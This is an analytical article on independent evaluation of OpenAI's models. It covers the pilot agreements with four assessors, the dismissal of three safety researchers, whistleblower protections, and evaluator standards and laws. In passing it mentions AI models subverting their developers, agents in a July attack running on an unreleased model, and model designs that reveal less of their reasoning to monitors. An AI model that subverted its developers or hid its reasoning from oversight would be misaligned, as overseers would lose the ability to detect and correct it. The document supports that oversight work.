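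Transluce will assess how well OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour work. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which Transluce posted on 13 November, sets out the conditions in unusual detail. Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, with access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They may read the models' raw chains of thought, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its systems are safe. They can also bring some of their own tests. OpenAI will decide whether to grant any further requests. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so refusing will be at least somewhat embarrassing for OpenAI.

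Goodfire's work is the least like independent assessment. The company specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, and its researchers will use the company's own software to monitor training runs and find the causes of bad behaviour. OpenAI says the work is mainly for its own researchers, who will use the findings to make models safer. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work, and he is probably right. He also relays a report by The Information, a technology news outlet, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Turning down that much money suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but helping OpenAI fix its models is still a different job from telling the public what is wrong with them.

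The table below compares the agreements. A dash marks an open question, and the agreement may well have a rule on it.

| Term | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether models subvert their developers and whether OpenAI would notice | Models' internal workings during training | Misbehaviour in one large training run; monitoring (preliminary) | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
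| Length | Four months | — | — | Six weeks |
| Payment from OpenAI | — | — | None, under METR's general policy | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| OpenAI approves the assessor's staff | — | — | — | Yes |
| Contact with employees | People OpenAI selects; Apollo may suggest names | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | — | Possibly approved researchers only |
| Redaction | Confidential material, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | — | — | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
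| Attestation | Required for publishing what employees say, unless Apollo can establish it independently | — | — | — |
| Internal-only models | Access to selected unreleased models | Access to internal models | Access to checkpoints from the chosen run | Access to at least one, but no publication of results |
| Escalation | — | — | — | OpenAI's contact person first, then executives and the Safety and Security Committee; the Committee directly if that is not enough |

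Transluce says that OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Any security officer would want the first two checks. The third is odd, because it lets the company under review help decide whether its reviewer has a conflict. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI approves each member of the research teams "in many cases", so Transluce may not be the only evaluator whose staff OpenAI vets.

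Probably the most damaging restriction in the table is that Transluce may study internal-only models but may not publish results about them. Most of the agents in the July attack ran on an unreleased research model, so under this rule an assessor who had spotted its behaviour beforehand could not have warned the public. Transluce could have told the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its full, unredacted findings. Transluce must first raise any dispute over access or redactions with its contact at OpenAI, and can then take it to OpenAI's executives and the Committee. If that is not enough, it can raise its concerns with the Committee directly. This route is better than most outside evaluators have had, but it still ends inside OpenAI, and none of the terms Transluce lists would let it stop a training run.

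### Approved interviewees and attestation

Apollo may have substantive conversations only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mother Jones reports that Transluce, too, can speak only to approved researchers, though Transluce's own post does not include this rule. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not yet approved.

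Some control over interviews is defensible, because an engineer working on an unannounced product may know secrets unrelated to subversion, and a list keeps visitors away from that engineer. But an employee who thinks managers are ignoring a danger cannot tell Apollo privately, because OpenAI will learn of the approach before Apollo hears the concern. This may especially deter the employees who have the most to report. A list also gives the company time to prepare the people on it. METR had tried to avoid this at Anthropic in 2025 by asking for employees who had not seen the company's written answers.

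The attestation terms govern how Apollo can use what it learns in conversation. Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend. Apollo cannot publish this on the engineer's word alone. If it finds logs that show the gap, it can report the gap without OpenAI's confirmation, although OpenAI may still ask for redactions. Alternatively, it can ask OpenAI to attest that the gap occurred. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

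The rule makes Apollo less likely to base a public accusation on a faulty memory or a casual remark over lunch. A formal statement also prevents the company from later dismissing the claim as a junior employee's mistake. The drawback is that Apollo has to show OpenAI what it has heard, and in a small team it may be easy to guess who said it. The rule's usefulness also depends on how specific Apollo can be about a refusal. Readers would learn very little from "OpenAI declined to confirm one statement about monitoring", but naming the weekend would more or less publish the claim.

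### How the terms compare with the pledges

OpenAI's agreements give evaluators less access than Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access, and METR has less access than it proposed. Apollo had called for "employee-equivalent access". It has a list of approved contacts and calls its pilot a first step towards broader rights.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI's announcement lists discussions with researchers and engineers among the resources on offer, so the individual agreements may differ from the general description. Von Arx also pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, from which an employee learns a great deal.

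The missing messages are a serious loss because people write to colleagues without an assessor in mind, and a thread from the week of a failed test is hard to tidy up afterwards. Still, it would be unreasonable to expect OpenAI to open its whole archive, which must be full of personal matters, legal advice and secrets unrelated to safety. Access to the channels of the teams under assessment would address much of the criticism while exposing less of that material.

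The terms fall short in two ways that have attracted less attention. Amodei's evaluators were to have ongoing access, but Apollo has four months and Transluce six weeks. His evaluators were also supposed to verify that a company keeps its commitments and to report incidents. OpenAI has instead given its assessors defined research questions, and an assessor studying one training run may never hear about an accident in another.

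The agreements' terms on publication are better. Transluce has editorial control over its report, and Apollo can publish independent conclusions. Both can explain how redactions affected their conclusions, which is what readers of the summer's monitoring review most needed to know. OpenAI can still remove the evidence behind a conclusion, so readers may have to rely on the assessor's word, but this is better than relying on OpenAI's own account.

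OpenAI's main reply to its critics is that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. It told NPR that it expects to deepen the relationships over time and to share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors were getting "deep access" to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. The lack of standards is a fair reason to begin with a pilot, and it may explain why the four agreements differ so much. It is a weaker excuse for giving less than Altman promised, since there were no standards when he made the promise either.

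Mother Jones objects that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI dictate different terms to each assessor. Different questions do need different access; METR, for instance, has little use for Goodfire's software. But separate negotiations leave each small organisation to bargain alone with a company that can choose another assessor. Mowshowitz, by contrast, is glad that OpenAI has let in credible people without being forced to, and he hopes the pilot will lead to what Altman described. Transluce's agreement gives some support to that hope, since OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 with broader and deeper access, although they have not settled the details.

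When OpenAI announced the first phase, none of the phase's reports had been published. Apollo has promised two, one on the incentives that training creates and one on its remaining three claims. Transluce has promised one, and its six weeks at OpenAI should end in mid-January 2027. Goodfire will publish findings as it works.

On 5 November, METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. NPR discusses it alongside the outside evaluations that came before the embedded programmes. The report increased concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI largely by itself, a prospect that has led some people in the field to call for new regulation.

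## The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

While OpenAI was negotiating terms with its future assessors, it dismissed three safety researchers who wanted outsiders to see more of its work. Tomek Korbak had been assigned as METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face inquiry. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang had signed a public letter calling for slower AI development. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information, which they deny. The dismissals matter for outside oversight whoever is right, because evaluators need employees who feel safe talking to them.

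### The leak inquiry

The dispute grew out of an argument about preserving developers' ability to read a model's chain of thought, which Balesni and Korbak had urged in a 2025 paper they led. By the summer of 2026, staff at several companies were discussing new designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs, and Balesni and some colleagues wrote a similar one inside OpenAI. Balesni told the Wall Street Journal, whose account appears in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, that he discussed the internal proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He also sent Greenblatt a copy without the company secrets, after OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

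On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but showed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist called the reporting "confused", but within weeks the company was looking for a leaker. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected source and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the researchers had set those chats to delete automatically. About a week later OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October.

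Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information, and METR has since hired him. He was campaigning against the new designs while working on METR's Hugging Face inquiry, and Korbak wrote to him on both OpenAI's Slack and Signal. A message between them might have been official business, advocacy or a leak, and nobody could check which after it was automatically deleted.

On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* lists the letter's recipients as board members, the Safety and Security Committee and two advisory bodies. The researchers urged OpenAI to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, to let its safety researchers continue talking openly with outsiders, and to keep its promise to embed outside assessors. They also asked for clear rules on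 how employees may work with safety organisations.

### What each side says

OpenAI replied the next day in a statement, which The Indian Express (2026) prints in full. The company said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also cited a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". It said it is extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI also said the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

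OpenAI gave no further details, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private. Withholding details is defensible because describing a leaked secret can leak it again, and a detailed public accusation could harm the people it names. But it also leaves outsiders with no way to check the company's account.

The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company and never received a written explanation for their dismissals. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but did not identify a message or a date. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says that in his exit call OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. In their letter, described in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three deny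 being the source of The Information's story and say they coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives.

Wang says OpenAI gave her a different reason, which was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had needed the access for earlier work and had asked OpenAI to remove it nearly a year before. She says she then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, which makes it hard to tell what Wang is supposed to have done wrong.

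Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking. Balesni has called the stated reasons a pretext, but he later sounded less certain. He says in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* that part of him wishes it had been a badly run investigation by tired and paranoid people.

Both sides could also be sincere, since a researcher may remove everything he considers secret from a document and a security officer may find that the rest still reveals something secret. OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024 with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher who had shared a memo with three outsiders. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* relays Aschenbrenner's account that he had taken out the confidential parts and that OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI (human-level AI) in 2027–2028. Aschenbrenner at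 least knew which line OpenAI had fired him over, so other people could judge whether it was secret.

In the 2026 case, the public does not know what information OpenAI is referring to, who received it or which written policy covered it. It is also unclear whether OpenAI found The Information's source, or whether Balesni's permission to speak to Greenblatt extended to sending him a document. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They asked for answers by 13 November, but no reply seems to have become public.

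### The effect on employees who talk to evaluators

Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or to raise safety concerns. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from the dismissed researchers. Mowshowitz observed that people still at OpenAI had not commented. Fear would explain their silence, but so would legal advice or not knowing what happened. Assessors could find out more by recording how many employees approach them each month, or by running an anonymous survey.

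OpenAI's vagueness about its reasons probably does some harm even if the dismissals were justified. If OpenAI had said that Korbak sent a particular diagram to a particular person, his colleagues could avoid doing that. An employee who has heard only that he communicated with METR in the wrong way has to guess what is forbidden, and the safest course is to say as little as possible.

Evaluators can lose important information when employees keep quiet. The House Democrats' letter, citing the New York Times, says that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. An outside evaluator who had heard the same warning in the spring would have known to examine how the company monitored its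 tests.

The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. OpenAI instead signed a new agreement with METR in November. When assessors may speak only to approved employees, those employees at least have clear permission to talk. Korbak thought he had that permission too.

### Which disclosures the law protects

Whistleblower laws limit what a company can punish its staff for revealing. They mostly protect people who report to a public authority or to their own employer, and METR is neither.

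California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against employees who report safety concerns, if those employees are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The employee must report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, anyone with authority over the employee, or certain colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem.

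On Balesni's account, the Act might protect what he told a senior executive about the new designs, provided he reasonably thought them dangerous enough. It would not protect him for sending the same proposal to Greenblatt. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. In court, OpenAI would presumably have to produce the details it has so far kept private.

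Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that SB 53 defines employees more narrowly and sets a higher threshold for protected information than SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024. SB 1047's definition would have included contractors and unpaid advisers who assess a model's risks, so it might have protected the evaluators as well.

California sued OpenAI in November under the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. An employee could help the attorney general fill those gaps. SB 53 may protect an employee who does so, but not one who tells METR the same things.

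In the European Union, the whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects employees and contractors who report internally or to a public authority. Those who go public are protected only in limited circumstances, for example if the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. A confidential talk with an evaluator normally fits none of these categories. However, the directive allows a company to have a third party, which could be an evaluator, run its internal reporting channel. This would protect staff who report to the evaluator, but mainly those in Europe, and most of OpenAI's researchers work in California.

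American securities rules forbid anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible violation of securities law to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Even a privately held company cannot legally enforce a confidentiality agreement to prevent such a report. An employee could therefore tell the SEC that a company had misled investors about its safeguards. The rule covers everyone, so an evaluator's non-disclosure agreement cannot stop the evaluator from reporting to the SEC either. This protection does not extend to disclosures to METR, and the Supreme Court held in 2018 that the Dodd-Frank Act, the main statute here, protects whistleblowers from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC.

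In 2024, insiders complained that OpenAI's agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators, which OpenAI denied. Its exit agreements had also barred former employees from criticising the company or disclosing that they had signed. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, including some who had since gone to work on safety evaluations. Some outside evaluators might therefore not have been free to criticise OpenAI. That year the company promised to release former staff from these terms and not to cancel their vested equity. *OpenAI fallout* noted that this was hard to check, because anyone still bound by the agreement could not say so.

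The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report AI dangers to regulators, Congress or their employer, but it leaves out private evaluators. It does not appear to have become law. Another federal bill could weaken existing protection. Wiblin writes in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that Anthropic has circulated a draft that would override most of SB 53, California's law on advanced AI. Even if the law's ban on retaliation survived, employees could hardly report breaches of transparency duties that no longer existed.

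### Who should write and enforce the rule

None of these laws clearly protects an employee who talks to a private evaluator, so the company's own rule on what employees can discuss matters a great deal. If the company writes that rule alone, the evaluator may not learn what is off limits until an employee gets into trouble. It would be better for the company and the evaluator to agree on the rule before work begins and give it to every employee in writing.

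Anthropic has gone some way towards this. In October, when it announced "employee-like access" for METR staff, it told employees to share information with them except in certain categories, such as model architectures, which it said carried a high risk of leaking. But Balesni's warning is about architecture, and an Anthropic employee who thought a new design would hide a model's reasoning could not explain the problem to METR without discussing the design. The rule could let the employee tell METR that a concern exists, and METR could then ask to see the details under tighter security.

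The rule should also specify a channel for these conversations. People are less candid on the company's Slack because the company can read it, but the company cannot check deleted Signal messages for leaks. A reasonable compromise would be a log that neither side can open without a board committee's consent.

A security team that suspects a leak should be able to cut off someone's access and preserve records the same day. Deciding whether to dismiss the person is a separate job, and the people whose work an outside evaluator is reviewing should not do it. Korbak says that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him. Korbak had earlier complained internally that METR would not get enough access. The public does not know who made the decision or whom the investigators answered to. Even if everyone acted fairly, employees could reasonably suspect that the company's leaders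 had punished someone for helping its reviewers.

An investigator should also ask the evaluator which contacts were part of its work. METR could presumably have said whether Korbak's messages to Greenblatt were, but it is not clear whether OpenAI asked METR about them. METR has declined to comment on the dismissals.

The existing policies on raising concerns help little with an appeal. OpenAI published its policy in October 2024, and Transformer criticises it for lacking specific protections and for sending reports to the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Most OpenAI staff are employed at will, so the company can dismiss them without giving a reason, and they may then lose valuable future payouts. Anthropic was preparing to publish its own whistleblowing policy in late 2025. Its October 2024 safety policy had already promised anonymous reporting to the officer in charge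 of that policy, or to the board if the complaint was about the officer. This is a sensible safeguard, but it covers reports of wrongdoing, not dismissals.

A company could let a retired judge or another independent person read the confidential evidence before it finalizes the dismissal of an evaluator's contact. Some leakers would claim they were only helping an evaluator, but they could do little further damage if they had already lost access. The appeal might take a couple of weeks. The public would not learn the secret, but it would learn whether somebody outside the company had found the evidence convincing.

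## Standards and laws on the independence of outside evaluators

In 2025 and 2026, evaluators, academics and legislators wrote general rules for outside evaluation so that small organisations would not have to negotiate every term alone with a much larger company. The rules cover conflicts of interest and publication in most detail. Nearly all of them let the company choose its evaluator, and few deal with what happens if the company does not invite that evaluator back.

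### AEF-1

AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, whose founding members, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), include METR, Transluce, the research organisation RAND and SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks. The European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI, endorsed key provisions of the standard. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) dates the first version to December 2025 and lists Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance, as its lead author. AEF-1 is firmer about what companies may do to evaluators than about evaluators' own ties, possibly because evaluators wrote it.

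SecureBio, which helped to write the standard, describes how it applies five conditions:

1. Sufficient access and resources. The evaluator discloses which versions of the model it had, and says so if its access was too limited to judge the risk. SecureBio also asks for a version without safety training or filters.
2. Limited conflicts of interest. The company may not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and payment may not depend on the results. The evaluator discloses its funding and any other conflict.
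3. Analytic autonomy. The evaluator chooses its methods and controls the analysis and the text. The company sees the report before publication so that it can point out confidential information.
4. Transparent methods and results. The evaluator publishes which tests it ran, with what tools and settings, and how the model scored.
5. Protection of sensitive information. The evaluator may withhold hazardous details and protected intellectual property, but the company cannot use redaction to hide a bad result. The evaluator tells readers whether the redactions affect its conclusions.

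The second condition allows company funding, and SecureBio asks some for-profit companies to pay for tests. The fifth condition gives the evaluator part of the security officer's job. SecureBio, for example, decides which biological details are too dangerous to publish. METR is a founding member of the Forum, yet the public summary of its summer monitoring review at OpenAI lacked the statement about redactions that the fifth condition requires.

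NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes how SecureBio applied AEF-1 to OpenAI's Astra. The standard advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to five, and SecureBio received four. SecureBio narrowed its work and disclosed the shortfall. AEF-1 did not get SecureBio more time, but the disclosure let readers see how rushed the test was. If SecureBio had refused the job, OpenAI would probably have released Astra anyway, with one fewer outside test.

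AEF-1's treatment of conflicts of interest has drawn sharper criticism. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the checklist question is whether staff "simultaneously work for" the company under review or a direct competitor. Someone who recently left the company, or who hopes to join it soon, can truthfully answer no. METR answered no in its November report on Anthropic, although one of its evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for the talks, so METR seems to have told readers about them even though the checklist question didn't cover them. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months.

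Bak-Coleman also notes that AEF-1 bars control by the company under review but not by its rivals. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI's models. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not stop the assessment. Bak-Coleman concedes that the investment alone does not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Two American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

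A few more questions on the form would easily close these gaps. No extra question would resolve Bak-Coleman's other complaint, that AEF-1 cannot stop evaluators from worrying about whether they will be invited back.

### The letter of 18 September

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under its independence rules, AI companies should not own or govern an embedded evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment may depend on the findings. The ban on other business would exclude Accenture, which Anthropic pays to evaluate its models. A company could pay the evaluator a flat fee, but the signatories also want funding to continue after an unflattering report.

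The remaining conditions go well beyond AEF-1. Each company should embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff, and prompt, unfiltered access to the board. Redactions should be time-limited and protect only critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety. Companies should not sue evaluators or otherwise retaliate against them for their conclusions. Of all the voluntary rules, this comes closest to protecting an evaluator from removal, but the signatories did not propose anyone to decide whether a company had ended a contract for an honest reason.

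Three members of Transluce's staff signed the letter in a personal capacity. Two months later, Transluce accepted terms from OpenAI that fall short of the letter on both access and contact with the board. It is hard to blame Transluce, since its only alternative was to go without access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who also signed, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

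### Assurance levels

A short review and a long investigation can both end in a report headed "independent assessment". Readers could tell the two apart if each report stated which of the four assurance levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues it had reached:

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly information the company supplies, and the system under test | Whether a particular system has certain properties |
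| 2 | More non-public material, including internal records and staff interviews | Whether the company as a whole manages its risks |
| 3 | Model internals and anything else the auditor asks to examine | Whether most kinds of concealment are absent |
| 4 | Enough to check the company's evidence without trusting it | Whether the company has deceived the auditor about anything important |

Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at level 1. They recommend that level as a baseline for all developers of frontier AI (the most capable systems), and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They think nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4. They also propose that an audit's conclusions lapse automatically when the facts behind them change, which is sensible for systems that companies update every few weeks.

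Their safeguards for independence fill several gaps in AEF-1. Auditors would have to disclose financial relationships and observe a cooling-off period when moving to or from an AI company. Standard terms would stop a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor. A nonprofit would supervise the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, which would counter the pressure to please clients. The company's board would receive the full report, as would regulators in some cases, while the public might get a summary or a redacted version. The supervisor and the accreditation scheme are still proposals.

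### The European Union

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, signatories should use independent external evaluators as well as their own tests when a model could pose a systemic risk, roughly a risk of very large-scale harm. A company may skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found no suitable evaluator. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers of such models to evaluate them, and following the code is a recognised way to show compliance.

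Under the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, an evaluator must be free from the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence". Yet the developer picks the evaluator and may well pay it. To decide how much dependence is too much, the AI Office has proposed scoring evaluators on qualifications and independence. It presented the proposal in July 2026 to experts from 19 organisations, who suggested criteria for scoring financial and management independence. The Office published its response in October as its current view, which it may change. Scores could be fairer than a pass or fail, since an evaluator that earns a small part of its income from a developer is more independent than one that would close without that income.

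The developer uses outside evaluators' results in a report that it sends to the AI Office. It has to publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. If the evaluation shows an unacceptable risk, the developer has committed not to go ahead until it has dealt with that risk, and the AI Office can investigate.

The European Commission may also appoint its own experts to evaluate a model. Its *Call for participants* (2026) left this group out of the July workshop. Such appointments are the strongest arrangement in any of these rules because the developer can neither choose nor dismiss the evaluator. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) welcomes the access in the Commission's draft rules, which covers model weights and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission could also order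 a developer to switch off logging, to prevent it from watching the tests and adjusting the model. After a bad result, the Commission could keep the model off the market, and the AI Act allows it to fine the developer.

The draft's independence criteria are weaker than its access powers. They cover only the previous 12 months, and the Commission only has to take them into account. Uuk notes that the European Medicines Agency restricts experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years, and that the European Food Safety Authority makes its experts declare five years of interests. He wants the Commission's experts to have no current ties to any developer, including research funding and computing access, and to wait 12 months before joining one. The waiting period would address cases like the job talks at METR. He also notes that the draft has no rule on publishing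 results, so the public might learn little even from an independent evaluation.

### Illinois, California and the White House

Illinois has gone further than the EU with SB 315, which from 2028 will require large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. "Retain" suggests that the developer will choose and pay the auditor. The audit will cover compliance with the law's requirements, which include publishing a safety framework that describes how the developer uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. A developer with an undemanding framework might therefore pass even if its models are not especially safe. Still, SB 315 contradicts NPR's report that no law requires third-party evaluation.

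In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets standards for "independent verification organizations" that would employ evaluators, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether evaluators should have to be embedded in the companies with the most powerful systems, and whether the state should define an adequate audit. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the state assembly, is concerned that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate. A registry makes auditors easier to identify, but they still have an incentive to please the companies that hire them.

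The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is looser than either state's approach. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The companies choose the evaluator, and no law penalizes them for ignoring the evaluator's findings. OpenAI's four November agreements may partly result from the accord, but OpenAI had promised embedded evaluators before signing it.

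An official audit requirement can also shield companies from blame. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly constructed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". For example, a developer whose model caused harm could defend itself by citing a clean report from an auditor it chose.

The table below compares the rules. A dash marks an open question.

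| Rule | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | What becomes public | What follows a bad report | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Company and evaluator agree | Company may, if pay does not depend on results | Methods, results, conflicts and limits on access | No penalty beyond publication | Yes, SecureBio, METR and Transluce |
| September letter | Company, which may not retaliate | Company may, on the same condition | Findings and evidence, after limited redaction | Evaluator can go to the board | Only in part |
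| Assurance levels | Company, on standard terms | Company for now | Summary or redacted report | Full report to the board and sometimes regulators | Level 1 only |
| EU code | Company | Company may, within limits the AI Office is still defining | A summary, where necessary | Company must reduce the risk; AI Office can act | In force, but scoring is a proposal |
| Experts appointed under the EU's AI Act | Commission | — | No rule in the draft | Restrictions on the model, fines | Draft rules only, as of April 2026 |
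| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer, it appears | Safety framework; — for the audit | — | No, audits start in 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | — | Companies, under present practice | Registry of evaluators | — | Too new |
| White House accord | Company | — | — | No legal penalty | Loosely, by OpenAI |

The table has no column for removal because in most rows whoever picks the evaluator can also decline to pick it again. The Commission's experts are the clear exception. Uuk proposes that the Commission revoke an expert's appointment if the expert's independence is compromised. This is a good reason for removal, and a developer could not invoke it by itself.

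### Who should pay

Payment by the company being evaluated is the quickest source of money and the norm in financial auditing. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, object that it makes auditors lenient. They cite the accountancy firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. The September letter's ban on other business targets this kind of conflict, but does less about an evaluator that depends on the audit fee alone.

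Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit, which would choose and pay the assessors. Assessors that worked with only one company would rotate after a set period. If each leading company had contributed 0.05% of its investment in general-purpose AI in 2025, it would have paid between $10 million and $50 million. That would fund many audits, but Anthropic's plan with Accenture averages at least $200 million a year from Anthropic alone.

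A pooled fund separates an auditor's verdict from the fee paid by the company it audits. Researchers have tested this approach with pollution auditors in India, but for AI it remains a proposal. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum provide the first money, but the Forum is the companies' own association. Companies could stop contributing if the fund kept choosing harsh assessors, and they could refuse to let those assessors in. Competitors that pool their money may also face antitrust problems, which is one reason to have an independent nonprofit run the fund.

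Government funding would end evaluators' financial dependence on the companies, and a government can also compel companies to give evaluators access. However, Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments alone have the expertise, staff and speed to do the work, and they want auditors to be free of political as well as commercial influence. In the United States, the president has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", according to CNBC, so large-scale federal funding seems unlikely soon. Under a compulsory levy, companies could fund the audits while a public body chose the auditors, but a legislature would have to impose the levy.

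Philanthropy already supports much of the field, including METR. Koivula and Tlaie call this funding unpredictable and too small for the demand. Bak-Coleman adds that AEF-1 allows donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator with several large donors is in a safer position than one with a single client, but its readers still need to know where the donors' money came from.

### How few evaluators there are

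Rough counts suggest that the field has a few dozen organisations at most. The AI Office selected 20 for its July workshop after a public call, though some may not run evaluations, since it also accepted applicants for their policy work. The AI Evaluator Forum had eight founding members. CNBC described the groups that Anthropic and OpenAI were turning to as a handful of small organisations, mostly nonprofits.

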